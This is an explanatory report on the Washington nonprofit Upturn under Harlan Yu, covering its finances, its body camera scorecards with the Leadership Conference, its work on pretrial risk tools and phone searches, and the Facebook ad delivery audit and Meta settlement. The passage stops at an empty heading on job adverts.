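# Upturn under Harlan Yu, 2011–2026: its staff, alumni and influence on algorithmic accountability

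## What Upturn is, who led it and how it was funded

Upturn is a research and advocacy nonprofit in Washington, D.C. Its staff investigate how automated systems affect people's access to jobs, housing, credit and public benefits, and their treatment by police and courts. Harlan Yu, a computer scientist, co-founded it in 2011 and led it until 2026, when the sociologist Tina M. Park succeeded him. In the autumn of 2025, when it advertised for Yu's successor, Upturn had 12 full-time staff and an annual budget of about $2 million.

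Upturn publishes research, and its staff use it in advocacy. The publications listed on its website include testimony to the D.C. Council, comments on proposed federal rules and briefs in other people's lawsuits. Upturn does much of this work with civil rights groups, including the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 200 US organizations.

The general aim is algorithmic accountability, which means making those who build or use automated decision systems explain them, have them tested, and answer for the harm the systems cause. For example, if a state agency's software cut a disabled woman's home-care hours, the agency would have to show her how the software reached that result, and restore the hours if the result was wrong.

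Evidence often comes from an algorithm audit, a test, often by outsiders, that compares an automated system's results for different groups of people. A researcher might send a hiring tool hundreds of pairs of résumés that are identical except for the applicant's name, and count how often the tool rejects résumés with each kind of name.

Disparate impact is the US legal doctrine that a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it burdens a protected group without sufficient justification. A gap between groups is not enough by itself. For example, a landlord who rejects everyone with an eviction record may break the law if this excludes far more Black applicants than white ones and the landlord cannot show a good enough reason for it.

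### From consulting firm to nonprofit

David Robinson and Harlan Yu founded a consulting firm, Robinson + Yu, in 2011. According to Upturn's *About* page, they advised nonprofits and foundations on technology policy, including voting, anti-censorship and consumer privacy. They renamed the firm Upturn in 2015, according to *Upturn inc*, a profile on InfluenceWatch, a watchdog site critical of left-leaning groups. In 2017 they turned it into a 501(c)(3), the US tax category for charities, which lets donors deduct their gifts.

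It is unclear whether companies ever hired the firm, which matters because Upturn now investigates companies. Upturn mentions only nonprofits and foundations, and InfluenceWatch describes a consultancy for "technological nonprofits", but neither names any clients. The nonprofit's public tax returns begin in 2017, too late to settle the question. Upturn's description is also self-reported, and it doesn't say that the founders turned down corporate work. Upturn continued to do a little consulting after it became a nonprofit. Its *Financial Statements* for 2022 and 2021 list consulting fees of $75,155 in 2021, just under 3 percent of that year's revenue, and $10,488 in 2022, again without naming the clients. The audited accounts for 2023 list no consulting fees.

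Robinson left early in the nonprofit's life and later worked at OpenAI. InfluenceWatch says he left in 2020, but the group's 2018 tax return, which appears in *Upturn Inc*, ProPublica's page of data from the group's filings, lists him as managing director only until August 2018. The tax return is the better evidence. After he left, Yu was the only founder in charge.

Yu earned a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering and computer science at Berkeley and a doctorate in computer science at Princeton. According to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, where he was a fellow, he held engineering and public policy jobs at Google, was a technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital civil liberties group) and worked at the US Department of Labor. Before Upturn, he researched open government, consumer privacy and electronic voting. He later worked on race and policing,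 focusing first on police body cameras and then on the tools officers use to search mobile phones.

On October 8, 2025, Upturn (2025) announced, without giving a reason, that Yu would step down in June 2026 after nearly 15 years. On April 17, 2026, Upturn (2026) named Park as his successor, and she started on May 11. She has a doctorate in sociology from Brown and had been head of inclusive research and design at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together technology companies and outside groups. More recently, she had contributed to the Luddite Lab Resource Hub at the Distributed AI Research Institute and studied the insurance industry's influence on AI with the Center for Democracy & Technology. FrameWorks Institute's *Harlan Yu* page now lists Yu as a US board member.

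### A sharper mission statement

Upturn changed how it described itself at about the same time. For years its mission was to advance "equity and justice in the design, governance, and use of technology". That phrase goes back at least to 2017, when the MacArthur Foundation used almost the same words for its first grant, according to the foundation's *Upturn* page. The advert for Yu's job opens with the statement that Upturn "challenges the material harms of AI, algorithms, and data on people's lives".

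The older sentence leaves room for well-designed and well-governed technology, and the longer text around it describes public discussions about technology as offering "new opportunities to change the status quo". In the advert, Upturn accuses corporations of using AI to "exploit working people, extract resources, and consolidate wealth and power" and governments of using it to enforce austerity, and it promises to support movements that want a different economic system. The new sentence begins with AI, which the older one did not mention.

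Upturn began using the new wording in the autumn of 2025, under Yu and months before the board chose Park. The accounts that Wegner CPAs (2025), Upturn's auditors, signed on May 7 of that year still used the old description. The advert was out by early October, and the announcement of Yu's departure also used the phrase "material harms". The old sentence was still on Upturn's website in February 2026, when InfluenceWatch quoted it.

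The change in mission may be smaller than it sounds. Upturn was already trying to "reduce the power of law enforcement and the carceral system", according to the *About* page with the old mission. And the recent work listed in the advert is largely regulatory and legal: proposals on workplace technology, and an argument that civil rights law should require companies to look for fairer algorithms.

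### Where the money comes from

From 2017 to 2024, contributions and grants made up about 98 percent of Upturn's revenue, and most of the rest was interest. The table's figures for 2017 to 2023 come from the tax returns on ProPublica's page, and those for 2024 come from the audit by Wegner CPAs. As of June 2026, Upturn had not posted accounts for any later year.

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Surplus or deficit | Net assets at year end |
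|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2017 | $1,125,996 | $171,144 | $954,852 | $954,852 |
| 2018 | $3,847,386 | $1,052,890 | $2,794,496 | $3,749,348 |
| 2019 | $989,116 | $1,179,186 | −$190,070 | $3,559,278 |
| 2020 | $1,297,649 | $1,545,291 | −$247,642 | $3,311,636 |
| 2021 | $2,696,130 | $1,708,382 | $987,748 | $4,299,384 |
| 2022 | $3,778,152 | $1,781,394 | $1,996,758 | $6,296,142 |
| 2023 | $827,647 | $1,994,293 | −$1,166,646 | $5,129,496 |
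| 2024 | $3,175,373 | $2,317,632 | $857,741 | $5,987,237 |

Upturn's expenses rise steadily, but its revenue varies because a few large grants arrive at irregular intervals. The Ford Foundation is by far the largest funder. It gave $525,000 in 2017, $3.05 million for 2018 to 2022 and $850,000 for 2021 to 2026. Its largest grant, listed in Ford Foundation's *General support for research and analysis of emerging issues in technology*, is $5.5 million for September 2022 to August 2027, which brings the total to $9.9 million. The MacArthur Foundation gave $2,455,000 in five grants between 2017 and 2024, all but $55,000 of it for general operations. Upturn reported $17.4 million in contributions for those years, so Ford's share is roughly 57 percent and MacArthur's 14 percent. These shares are approximate because foundations and grantees do not always count a grant in the same year or at the same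 value. InfluenceWatch also names the Open Society Foundations, Luminate, the Heising-Simons Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation as funders, and the Democracy Fund lists Upturn among its general operating grants.

At the end of 2024, donors had restricted $4,736,649 of Upturn's net assets, or 79 percent, to a named purpose or period. But 95 percent of that sum carried only a time limit, so Upturn had to keep it for later years' operations and could then spend it as it liked. Only $236,304 had a named purpose, either strengthening the institution or work on AI policy. A grant that Ford calls "general support", meaning the recipient can spend it freely, can therefore count as restricted simply because it covers future years.

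Personnel accounted for 86 percent of Upturn's spending in 2024, and the office cost $20,624. Upturn's *Compensation Policy* (2025) limits the highest base salary to three times the lowest. In the December 2025 version, a new research associate earned $65,000 and the executive director $190,909, a ratio of 2.94. The advert for Yu's job offered a non-negotiable $195,000, exactly three times the lowest salary. The policy lets the board make exceptions, but otherwise the director cannot get a raise from that level unless the lowest salary also rises.

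### The deficit of 2023

In 2023 Upturn reported revenue of $827,647, expenses of $1,994,293 and year-end net assets of $5,129,496. A deficit like this can be routine for a charity on multi-year grants because of how charities record promised money. When a funder makes an unconditional promise to pay over several years, the charity books the whole sum as revenue in the year of the promise, less a discount for money that will arrive later. If a foundation promises $4 million over five years, most of it counts as revenue in the first year. The charity receives and spends the remaining installments over the next four years, but almost none of that money counts as new revenue.

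Upturn's accounts fit this pattern to the dollar. Ford approved $4 million in November 2022. According to the audit notes, the discount on all outstanding promises of funding to Upturn rose by $238,777, from $12,261 at the end of 2021 to $251,038 at the end of 2022.

$4,000,000 − $238,777 = $3,761,223

That figure exactly matches Upturn's contributions for 2022. Upturn's *Financial Statements* for 2023 and 2022 show that one donor provided effectively all of that year's contributions. They do not name the donor, but the matching figures mean it was almost certainly Ford.

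The following year Upturn recorded $772,336 in contributions, but $120,035 of that came from a reduction in the discount on earlier pledges. Funders were also paying what they had already promised, and the total they still owed fell from $3,860,000 to $2,890,000. Because of these payments, Upturn's cash fell by only $222,097, less than a fifth of the reported deficit of $1,166,646.

Timing explains only part of the deficit, because Upturn also spent some of its savings. Its unrestricted funds fell by $405,142, even after it added $1,504,923 from earlier grants whose restrictions had ended.

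The table below estimates how long Upturn's reserves would last if it received no new grants and its costs stayed flat. Because the answer depends on what counts as a reserve, the table uses three measures, each divided by spending in the same year.

| Measure | End of 2023 | Months of spending | End of 2024 | Months of spending |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All net assets | $5,129,496 | 31 | $5,987,237 | 31 |
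| Cash in the bank | $2,488,369 | 15 | $3,565,080 | 18 |
| Net assets without donor restrictions | $1,301,147 | 8 | $1,250,588 | 6 |

If every funder pays on schedule, the first row applies, and Upturn's net assets would last about two and a half years. This is the most generous estimate, because more than half of those net assets at the end of 2023 were money that funders had promised but not yet paid. The money Upturn could spend on anything at any time would have lasted about eight months, and the board had set most of it aside as an operating reserve.

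### Independence and dependence

The clearest benefit of this model is financial independence from technology companies, none of which appears among the funders named above. Upturn has used that independence in publications that include a Federal Trade Commission complaint about the consulting firm Deloitte and an employment discrimination charge against Meta, both of which would be hard to file against a sponsor. The model did not rule out contact with the industry, since one purpose of MacArthur's 2017 grant was "engaging with major technology companies driving AI development".

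Long grants also pay for slow work. In December 2019 Upturn went to court, with lawyers who worked for free, to obtain the New York Police Department's records on phone-search tools. In October 2020 it published *Mass Extraction*, a national study of such tools, which it calls the most comprehensive examination of the subject. A group that had to bill clients for its hours would struggle to do this kind of research, because it earns no fees and can take months to produce a page of findings.

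Upturn's funding depends on very few people's decisions. Effectively all of its contributions came from four donors in 2021, one in 2022, three in 2023 and four in 2024. Spread evenly over their terms, Ford's two most recent grants come to $1.27 million a year, about 55 percent of what Upturn spent in 2024. If Ford changed its priorities, Upturn would have to let staff go, because cutting travel or rent would not replace the lost money.

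It is harder to tell whether funders also shape what Upturn studies. MacArthur's 2017 award was for general operations, but in describing it the foundation singled out the effects of artificial intelligence and listed the kinds of output it had in mind. Two small later grants, $25,000 in 2023 and $30,000 in 2024, paid for meetings on AI policy. This looks more like encouragement than control. Upturn's 2025 mission statement is some evidence against close steering, since its language about corporations is far harsher than anything in the grant descriptions. Still, grant records would not include projects that staff never proposed because they expected no one to fund them.

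Park took over when these grants were close to ending. Ford's $850,000 grant ended in September 2026, and its $5.5 million grant ends in August 2027. MacArthur's three-year, $900,000 award also ends in 2027.

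## Police body cameras and the partnership with the Leadership Conference

Upturn's best-known project with the Leadership Conference was about police body cameras. Many US police departments bought them after an officer killed Michael Brown, a Black teenager, in Ferguson, Missouri, in August 2014. Supporters hoped the recordings would expose misconduct, but civil rights groups worried that police would control the footage and use it mostly to watch the communities they already policed most heavily.

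The coalition brought its member groups and the attention of federal officials to the partnership. On January 30, 2015, it sent recommendations on body cameras to President Obama's policing task force (Leadership Conference, 2015). In March, the head of the Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Assistance, which gives grants to local police, asked the coalition for material for a federal guide to cameras. The coalition sent some by the end of the month (Leadership Conference, 2015).

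Upturn, then still a consulting firm, brought people who could read police policies closely and grade them. An article excerpted in Stanford CIS's *Why Body Camera Programs Fail* calls Yu the author of the scorecard that the partners published. The Center for Media Justice also worked on it, according to MediaJustice's *Police Body Worn Cameras*.

### From five principles to eight criteria

The partners began with a shared statement, which 34 groups released on May 15, 2015, according to the Leadership Conference's *Civil Rights, Privacy, and Media Rights Organizations Weigh in* (2015). Upturn's *Civil Rights Principles on Body Worn Cameras* (2015) gives the full text and says Upturn coordinated the drafting, while New America's *OTI Joins Broad Coalition of Civil Rights and Privacy Advocates* credits the Leadership Conference with spearheading the statement. Both may be right, since Upturn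 could have coordinated the drafting while the Leadership Conference gathered support. Upturn's list of signatories includes the NAACP and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), but not Upturn itself.

The signatories asked police departments to do five things:

- Write camera policies in public, with local residents and civil rights advocates.
- Use cameras only for narrow purposes, with careful limits on facial recognition.
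- Set clear rules for recording, storage and access, and discipline officers who break them.
- Release footage of police force to the public on request, and give footage to people who need it for a complaint or a criminal defense.
- Bar officers from watching footage before they file their reports.

In November 2015 the partners turned these principles into eight criteria and graded 25 departments. They chose the 15 largest departments that had cameras or would soon have them, then added ten because of federal grants, recent notoriety or promising rules (Leadership Conference and Upturn, *Police Body Worn Cameras*, 2015). The results therefore don't describe American policing in general.

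A department got a green check for each criterion it fully met, a yellow circle for each it partly met, and a red X where its policy ignored the issue or contradicted the principles. If a department had not published its policy, the graders entered a question mark for the criteria they could not judge. The table compares the standard for a green check with Washington, D.C.'s June 2015 policy.

| Criterion | Standard for a green check | Washington's policy |
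|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Current policy is easy to find on the department's website | Dedicated page with the policy, answers to common questions and sample footage |
| Officer discretion | Clear rules on when to record, and concrete reasons for any failure | Long list of events to record; officers must document any delay, failure or interruption |
| Personal privacy | Vulnerable people, such as victims of sex crimes, must give informed consent | Special care with patients and victims of family violence, but no stated right to opt out |
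| Viewing before reports | Officers file a first report before watching, in all incidents | Officers may watch while writing reports |
| Retention | Department deletes unflagged footage within six months | Minimum storage periods, often 90 days, but no duty to delete |
| Tampering and misuse | Ban on tampering and unauthorized access, with all access logged or audited | Ban on tampering, and an "audit log" of unclear scope |
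| Access for complainants | People filing misconduct complaints may see all relevant footage | They may watch only if nobody else appears in the recording |
| Biometrics | Sharp limits on facial recognition and similar tools | No limits |

The partners read policies strictly. Washington's policy did not make clear whether its "audit log" recorded everyone who opened a video or only which files the department added and deleted, so they withheld full credit. They praised Washington for giving complainants a specific way to see footage, but noted that the department would turn away anyone whose encounter took place on a busy street. Washington ran one of the more open camera programs in the group, but under the published rules it could get only the lowest mark on three criteria: whether officers could view footage before writing reports, retention, and biometrics.

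### The three editions

In the first edition of the scorecard, only Baltimore had a rule on facial recognition. Philadelphia, Detroit and San Antonio had deployed cameras without publishing a policy. At the launch, the partners announced in the Leadership Conference's *Scorecard Evaluates Safeguards for Body Camera Programs in 25 Police Departments* (2015) that Atlanta and Ferguson had received the lowest mark on all eight criteria. They corrected this in version 1.02 of the scorecard, dated the same month, in which only Ferguson received the lowest mark on all eight.

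The August 2016 edition covered 50 departments. None met all eight criteria, and only 13 met more than two, according to the Leadership Conference's *Scorecard of 50 Local Police Body Camera Programs Shows Nationwide Failure*. Ferguson and Fresno failed all eight. Nearly half the departments did not make their policies easy to find on their websites.

By 2017, Upturn and the Leadership Conference were grading the body camera programs of 75 local police departments. In the Leadership Conference's *Updated Scorecard and New Report Examine Local Police Body Camera Programs*, they reported that four departments let complainants see all relevant footage, seven limited facial recognition, and 11 deleted unneeded footage within six months. None required officers to write every report before watching the footage.

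### Did the scorecards change policies?

Between August 2016 and the 2017 edition, 18 of the 51 departments that the partners had graded before made minor improvements to their rules, seven got worse and 26 kept the same scores.

Comparing totals across editions is less useful, because the partners kept adding departments. In 2016 the Leadership Conference announced that five more departments had "followed suit" after Baltimore limited facial recognition. Only one of the five, Parker, Colorado, had been in the first edition, so the other four might have had their limits all along. The Washington Examiner's *Civil rights group* (2016) counted Dallas's rule on deleting footage among the positive changes, but Dallas had put that rule in a draft policy in May 2015, six months before the first scorecard.

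Chicago is a better candidate. It had no express rule letting complainants see footage in 2015 but appeared to have one by 2016. But a body camera law that Illinois passed in 2015 could explain the change.

The Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Assistance also paid for experts to review the camera policies of departments that received its grants, and those experts used their own scorecard. CNA's *Key Trends in BWC Policy and Practice* (2018) analyzes 212 of these policies. Chicago, Los Angeles and Washington each received $1 million from the Justice Department for cameras in 2015, so two groups probably scored their policies.

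Besides publishing grades, the partners filed a joint objection to the New York Police Department's proposed rules, as Upturn's *The NYPD's Body Cam Guidelines Need Fixing* records. Yu (2017), in *Philadelphia City Council Testimony on the Ongoing Implementation of Body-Worn Cameras*, criticized the city's policy before its council. A scorecard could help with this lobbying because a council member could see which city had a better rule and copy its wording. That is a plausible route to influence, but the scores alone are not enough to establish how often it worked. Crediting the scorecards with the 18 improvements would require knowing how many similar departments improved without being graded.

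### Should officers watch the video first?

*The Illusion of Accuracy*, which the partners published with the 2017 scorecard, argues that officers should write down what they remember before they see any footage. A chest camera can record things the officer never noticed and miss things the officer saw. An officer who watches the footage first may unintentionally mix it with memory, and because nobody can then separate the two, the written report is no longer independent evidence.

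This matters most when police use force. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that courts must judge force from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer at the scene, without hindsight. Suppose an officer shoots a man who reaches into his jacket, and the video later shows the handle of a gun. If the officer watches the video before writing his report, he may sincerely report that he saw the gun, and an investigator can no longer find out whether he saw it at the time.

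The partners proposed "clean reporting," in which an officer writes a first report from memory, then watches the footage and adds a second report with any corrections. Yu compared this to how police usually treat eyewitnesses, asking for their account before showing them any footage.

In 2014 the Police Executive Research Forum, which advises police chiefs, recommended letting officers watch footage before giving their account of an incident. It argued that stress distorts memory, that video is often the better record, and that a harmless mismatch between the account and the video could make an honest officer look like a liar. Anderson (2025) notes that some officers still fear losing credibility this way. Los Angeles went further in 2015 and required officers to watch the footage before writing their reports.

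The research partly supports each side. The Department of Justice's *Officer Review of Body-Worn Camera Recordings After an Incident*, published in 2024, summarizes several experiments. In one with 362 police recruits, those who watched their footage made fewer factual errors. In another, with 61 officers, watching made memories of the event more accurate overall, but officers also dropped some details they had first recalled and added new ones. The partners' claim that unrestricted viewing makes reports less accurate is therefore weak if accuracy means matching what happened, but much stronger if it means recording what the officer perceived, which is the relevant question under *Graham*.

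The best evidence for clean reporting comes from a training exercise with 102 Dutch officers, which the Department of Justice also described. Officers who wrote their reports before watching the video did about as well as those who watched first, and their reports improved significantly after they watched it and made corrections. Investigators then had both the original account and a version corrected against the video.

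Police departments have moved partway toward the coalition's position. Of the departments that received federal camera grants in 2015, 95 percent let officers watch footage before giving a statement about a critical incident such as a shooting, compared with 71 percent of the 2020 grantees. In 2023 the Police Executive Research Forum reversed its advice for critical incidents and recommended interviewing officers before they view footage. The partners had wanted a ban on early viewing for every incident, but 95 percent of grantees in both years allowed it for routine reports.

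This shift is hard to trace to Upturn. The Department of Justice's bibliography cites psychologists, legal scholars and police groups, but nothing by Upturn or the Leadership Conference. Their argument may still have spread indirectly. *Write Before You Watch* (Farber, 2024) makes much the same case for writing first and adding a separate report later.

The dispute is also still unresolved. In May 2024 the Major Cities Chiefs Association recommended letting officers watch the footage first, and the Department of Justice listed both that approach and delayed viewing as best practices. Some police advocates now want to delay viewing for their own reasons. Calibre Press's *The Case for Delaying Video Review in Officer-Involved Critical Incident Investigations* (2026) warns that wide-angle lenses can make a threat look farther away than it seemed to the officer.

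### Written rules and police conduct

The partners graded written policies and acknowledged that a policy is only as good as its enforcement. Trials have had mixed results on whether cameras change what officers do. Farber cites an experiment in Las Vegas in which officers with cameras used force less often and drew fewer complaints. According to Reason's *Body Cameras*, a 2015 study found that cameras halved the use of force and cut complaints by 90 percent, but later research found less force only where officers had little choice about when to record. If the later research is right, the scorecard's criterion on officer discretion matters for how often officers use force.

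Washington ran one of the largest trials, with more than 2,000 officers, and in 2017 its researchers reported no detectable effect on the use of force or on complaints. The city required officers to record the long list of events shown above. This suggests that having detailed rules does not guarantee that cameras will reduce force.

Cameras can still provide evidence after an incident, but only if people outside the department get to see the footage. Crime and Justice News' *Are Police Body Cameras Failing To Provide Transparency And Accountability?* summarizes an investigation that found departments often delayed, edited or withheld footage. The 2015 principles had called for the release of all footage of police using force.

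### How Yu's view of cameras hardened

Yu never thought cameras were enough on their own. When the first scorecard launched, he said the aim was to "help departments improve their policies", and in 2016 he still spoke of cameras' "promise of officer accountability". By December 2017 he was more pessimistic. In *The Benefits of Police Body Cams are a Myth* (2017), he and Malkia Cyril of the Center for Media Justice wrote that cameras "mirror the power and the interests of the police". They expected no meaningful accountability from cameras without deeper reforms and real community oversight.

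Yu's demands also changed. In 2017, he helped Washington's police hold community meetings about their camera trial. Later, when the camera maker Axon was considering AI features, Upturn and other groups wrote to the company's ethics board. In Stanford CIS's *Axon's police body cams could be getting an AI upgrade*, Yu explains that they wanted a "bright ethical line" around real-time facial recognition. In June 2020, during the protests over George Floyd's murder, Yu asked the city to substantially cut spending on police surveillance technology in his *DC Council Testimony on the Police Budget and Surveillance Technologies*. Upturn described the testimony as consistent with local Black-led calls to defund the police.

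Yu's proposed solutions changed more than his view of the problem. The 2015 principles already warned that cameras could become "instruments of injustice". Yu at first hoped that better rules could prevent this, but later he wanted the police to have less of the technology.

### Risk scores before trial

The partners also worked on pretrial risk assessment. Risk assessment tools use facts such as age and past convictions to estimate whether an arrested person will miss court or be arrested again if released. Judges may consult the score when deciding whether to jail someone before trial.

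More than 100 organizations signed a statement of civil rights concerns that the Leadership Conference published in July 2018. They opposed using risk assessment tools in pretrial decisions. For places that used them anyway, they set conditions, including that a tool should never recommend detention and that nobody should be detained without an individual hearing.

*Danger Ahead* (2018), by Logan Koepke and David Robinson of Upturn, warned of "zombie predictions", which come from data that predates a reform. If a county starts texting people reminders of their court dates and more of them show up, a tool built on older records will still predict the old rate of missed hearings and make people look riskier than they now are. Koepke and Robinson also worried that scores would make a vague idea of "dangerousness" look scientific.

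A high score can also be misleading. Upturn's *Criminal Courts* page highlights that in Cook County, Illinois, 99 percent of defendants whom the tool rated "high risk" for pretrial violence did not commit any. Such a group can have a higher rate of violence than average even though almost everyone in it commits none.

Defenders of the tools reply that judges already make predictions, often badly. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju, Leskovec and colleagues used New York City records to simulate release decisions based on an algorithm. They estimated that it could reduce jailing by up to 42 percent without increasing crime. That is a strong argument against relying only on judges' instincts, but the estimate depends on courts following the algorithm and using it to release more people. Koepke and Robinson were partly concerned about how courts would actually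 use the scores. Upturn later asked Pennsylvania's highest court not to order such a tool for Philadelphia as part of bail reform.

### *Mass Extraction* and police phone searches

The scorecards had mostly graded documents that police had written. *Mass Extraction* (2020), Upturn's study of tools that copy and search the contents of mobile phones, covered a subject whose basic facts were unknown, so staff sent more than 110 public records requests to police agencies. Upturn published the findings under its own name.

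Upturn found that at least 2,000 agencies, across all 50 states and Washington, D.C., had bought tools for searching phones. Police used them in both serious cases and minor ones such as shoplifting, and often searched phones without a warrant after the owner agreed. Upturn recommended banning these consent searches because people facing an officer may not feel free to refuse.

Upturn sued the New York police in 2019 because they did not hand over records it wanted. The law firm Shearman & Sterling and the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York privacy group, represented Upturn. Upturn concludes from the study that "every American is at risk" of a forensic phone search. The purchasing records show that the tools are widely available, but not how likely any one person is to be searched.

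*Mass Extraction* shows Upturn's own contribution more clearly than the scorecards do, because Upturn uncovered and published new facts without a coalition behind it. But the report had less political backing than the camera principles, which 34 organizations had supported.

### The coalition's own technology center

The partnership continued in a looser form as attention turned to AI. Before President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, Upturn and other civil rights, technology and research groups wrote to the White House, asking his administration to keep civil rights protections central. Upturn had earlier urged the White House science office to apply Biden's commitment to racial equity to its AI work.

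The Leadership Conference opened the Center for Civil Rights and Technology in 2023. In 2015 it had relied on Upturn for detailed technical work on cameras, but it now has its own technology policy specialists. It no longer depends on Upturn as its main source of expertise, though it can still use Upturn's research and sign letters with it. Upturn's website still lists the 2017 camera scorecard as the latest edition.

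## The Facebook advertising audit, and where Bogen, Rieke and Robinson went next

Upturn had used public records laws to study police departments, but those laws don't cover private companies. Miranda Bogen and Aaron Rieke of Upturn joined researchers at Northeastern University and the University of Southern California to study Facebook's advertising system. The team bought adverts like any other customer and recorded who saw them. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) showed that Facebook could send job and housing adverts to very different people even when the buyer chose the same audience each time. Early experiments by Hannah Masuga, a graduate fellow at Upturn, inspired the study.

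### How Facebook chooses who sees an advert

An advertiser writes an advert, sets a budget and chooses who is eligible to see it, which is called targeting. Ad delivery comes next: Facebook's own system picks which of those eligible people actually see the advert. Whenever there is space in someone's feed, Facebook holds an instant auction among the adverts aimed at that person. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

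Total value = advertiser's bid × estimated chance that the person will act + quality score

Suppose a trucking company and a nursing home each bid $5 for a click from the same woman. If Facebook predicts a 1 percent chance that she will click on the trucking advert and a 3 percent chance that she will click on the nursing home's, the bids are worth 5 cents and 15 cents. Unless the trucking advert has a higher quality score, she sees the nursing home's advert, even though the trucking company wanted to reach her too.

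Before 2019, most criticism of discrimination in Facebook advertising was about targeting. Researchers had suspected that ad delivery could also discriminate, but they had little evidence from real platforms.

### The experiment

The team spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of adverts. In the main tests, they ran the adverts at the same time with the same target audience and budget, changing only the content and the page it linked to. The adverts therefore faced the same competition, so large differences in who saw them had to come from how Facebook handled the content.

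Facebook tells advertisers how many men and women an advert reached, but not their race, so the researchers inferred race from location. Using North Carolina's public voter records, which list each voter's race and address, they built an audience of white voters from around Raleigh and Wilmington and Black voters from around Charlotte, Greensboro and other cities. They then counted viewers Facebook reported in Raleigh as white and those in Charlotte as Black. They could not infer race for the roughly 10 percent of deliveries that went to people outside the chosen areas.

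They advertised 11 kinds of job, each with five different pictures, and several kinds of housing.

| Advert | Who saw it |
|---|---|
| Lumber jobs | More than 90% men, more than 70% white |
| Supermarket jobs | 85% women |
| Taxi jobs | 75% Black |
| Janitor jobs | More than 65% women, more than 75% Black |
| Housing, highest Black share | More than 72% Black |
| Housing, lowest Black share | 51% Black |

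A plain advert for Google, run alongside the housing adverts, also reached an audience that was about 72 percent Black. The evidence of skew is therefore the gap of about 20 points between housing adverts, not their distance from an even split. The housing adverts showed little skew by gender.

The team also tested whether Facebook was reacting to users' clicks or classifying the adverts itself. They made pictures 98 percent transparent, so that people saw a blank white square but software could still read the image. When they aimed these adverts at all US users, the audience was about 58 percent men for the "masculine" pictures and 44 percent for the "feminine" ones. Since users could not see the pictures, Facebook was almost certainly classifying them automatically.

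Budget also affected the audience, which was more than 55 percent men for the cheapest campaigns and less than 45 percent men for the most expensive. This was probably because other advertisers were bidding more to reach women.

### What the audit could not show

The researchers tested only their own adverts, so they could not say how Facebook delivered adverts for lumber jobs or rental homes in general. They also could not tell which feature of a housing advert caused the skew.

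The racial figures for job adverts are less reliable than those for housing. The team ran each housing advert twice, swapping which region had the white voters and which had the Black voters. They ran the job adverts in only one arrangement, so differences between, say, Raleigh and Charlotte could explain part of the racial gap. The gender figures don't have this problem.

The audit also did not establish that Facebook had broken the law, or that anyone had lost a job. Facebook could reply that it was showing people what interested them. The researchers partly accepted this for music, where adverts for country and hip-hop albums went to very different audiences. They were concerned about jobs and housing because the law protects people from discrimination in these areas, and because an individual can lose out when Facebook makes a prediction about people like her. A woman who wants to work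 in a lumber yard can pick up a newspaper that mostly men read, but she can't easily find out which adverts Facebook didn't show her.

### The federal case

The audit came out on April 3, 2019, six days after the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) charged Facebook with housing discrimination. HUD had opened its case in August 2018, so the audit did not prompt it. In 2016 ProPublica reporters had bought housing adverts that excluded people by "ethnic affinity", and in March 2018 the National Fair Housing Alliance and other groups sued Facebook. Facebook settled that lawsuit in March 2019 by agreeing to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit adverts by age, gender or ZIP code. The settlement did not require Facebook to change how it delivered adverts.

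The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2022), filed in June, alleged among other claims that Facebook's delivery system steered housing adverts by race. It did not cite the 2019 audit. Its main evidence was the government's own test of more than 150 adverts for homes in two neighboring New York towns, one mostly Black and one mostly white. The government chose equal numbers of Black and white users, similar in income, age and sex, and found that Facebook disproportionately sent each town's adverts to users of that town's majority race.

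A less famous study that Rieke co-wrote is more directly linked to the case. As part of the 2019 settlement, Facebook had changed its tool for finding people who resemble an advertiser's existing customers. The new version, Special Ad Audience, did not use age, gender or several other facts. In *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) gave both versions a list containing only men. The old tool produced an audience that was more than 99 percent male. The new tool's audience was still more than 95 percent male, because users' other data revealed their gender.

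The government used the same 99 and 95 percent figures in its complaint and attributed them to an academic paper from December 2019, which is almost certainly this one. In the settlement, Facebook's parent company, by then renamed Meta, agreed to stop using Special Ad Audience for housing adverts.

The 2019 audit is harder to credit with the changes to ad delivery. HUD was already investigating, and only the government could make Meta accept a court-supervised settlement. But when HUD charged Facebook, the company claimed that the agency had "no evidence" that ad delivery discriminated, and the audit made such evidence public within days. Its method also lasted, and Imana and colleagues credit it with the first test that used paired adverts to separate the platform's choices from the advertiser's. They attribute the pressure for change to journalists, civil rights audits and academic research.

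### The settlement and how VRS works

Meta denied wrongdoing in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) and paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum. Meta earned about that much from advertising every half minute in 2021. More importantly, the agreement required Meta to build the Variance Reduction System (VRS) for housing adverts.

VRS compares the people eligible to see an advert with those who are shown it, by gender and estimated race. For gender, the formula is:

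Variance = ½ × (|eligible share of men − actual share of men| + |eligible share of women − actual share of women|)

If men make up half the eligible audience but get only 40 percent of showings, the variance is ½ × (0.10 + 0.10), or 10 percent. Meta would have to shift a tenth of all showings from women to men to close the gap. People who see more adverts on Meta's platforms count for more in the eligible shares.

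Meta narrows the gap by changing bids. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes how VRS uses a numerical summary of the user and the direction of the advert's current gap to determine whether to raise the bid for that user. A higher bid makes the advert more likely to win the auction. Meta does not give VRS the user's race or gender, but the summary can still help it steer adverts toward the underserved group because other data can stand in for those facts. Special Ad Audience reproduced gender gaps for much the same reason.

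To measure the results by race, Meta estimates users' race from their surnames and ZIP codes. It adds random noise to the totals to protect privacy.

For housing adverts with at least 1,000 showings, Meta had to keep variance at or below 10 percent for gender on 91.7 percent of adverts and for estimated race on 81 percent. Guidehouse, the outside reviewer, verified that Meta met its targets from May to August 2024. But Meta paid Guidehouse and supplied the data, and Guidehouse ran no test adverts of its own.

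### The charge over job adverts

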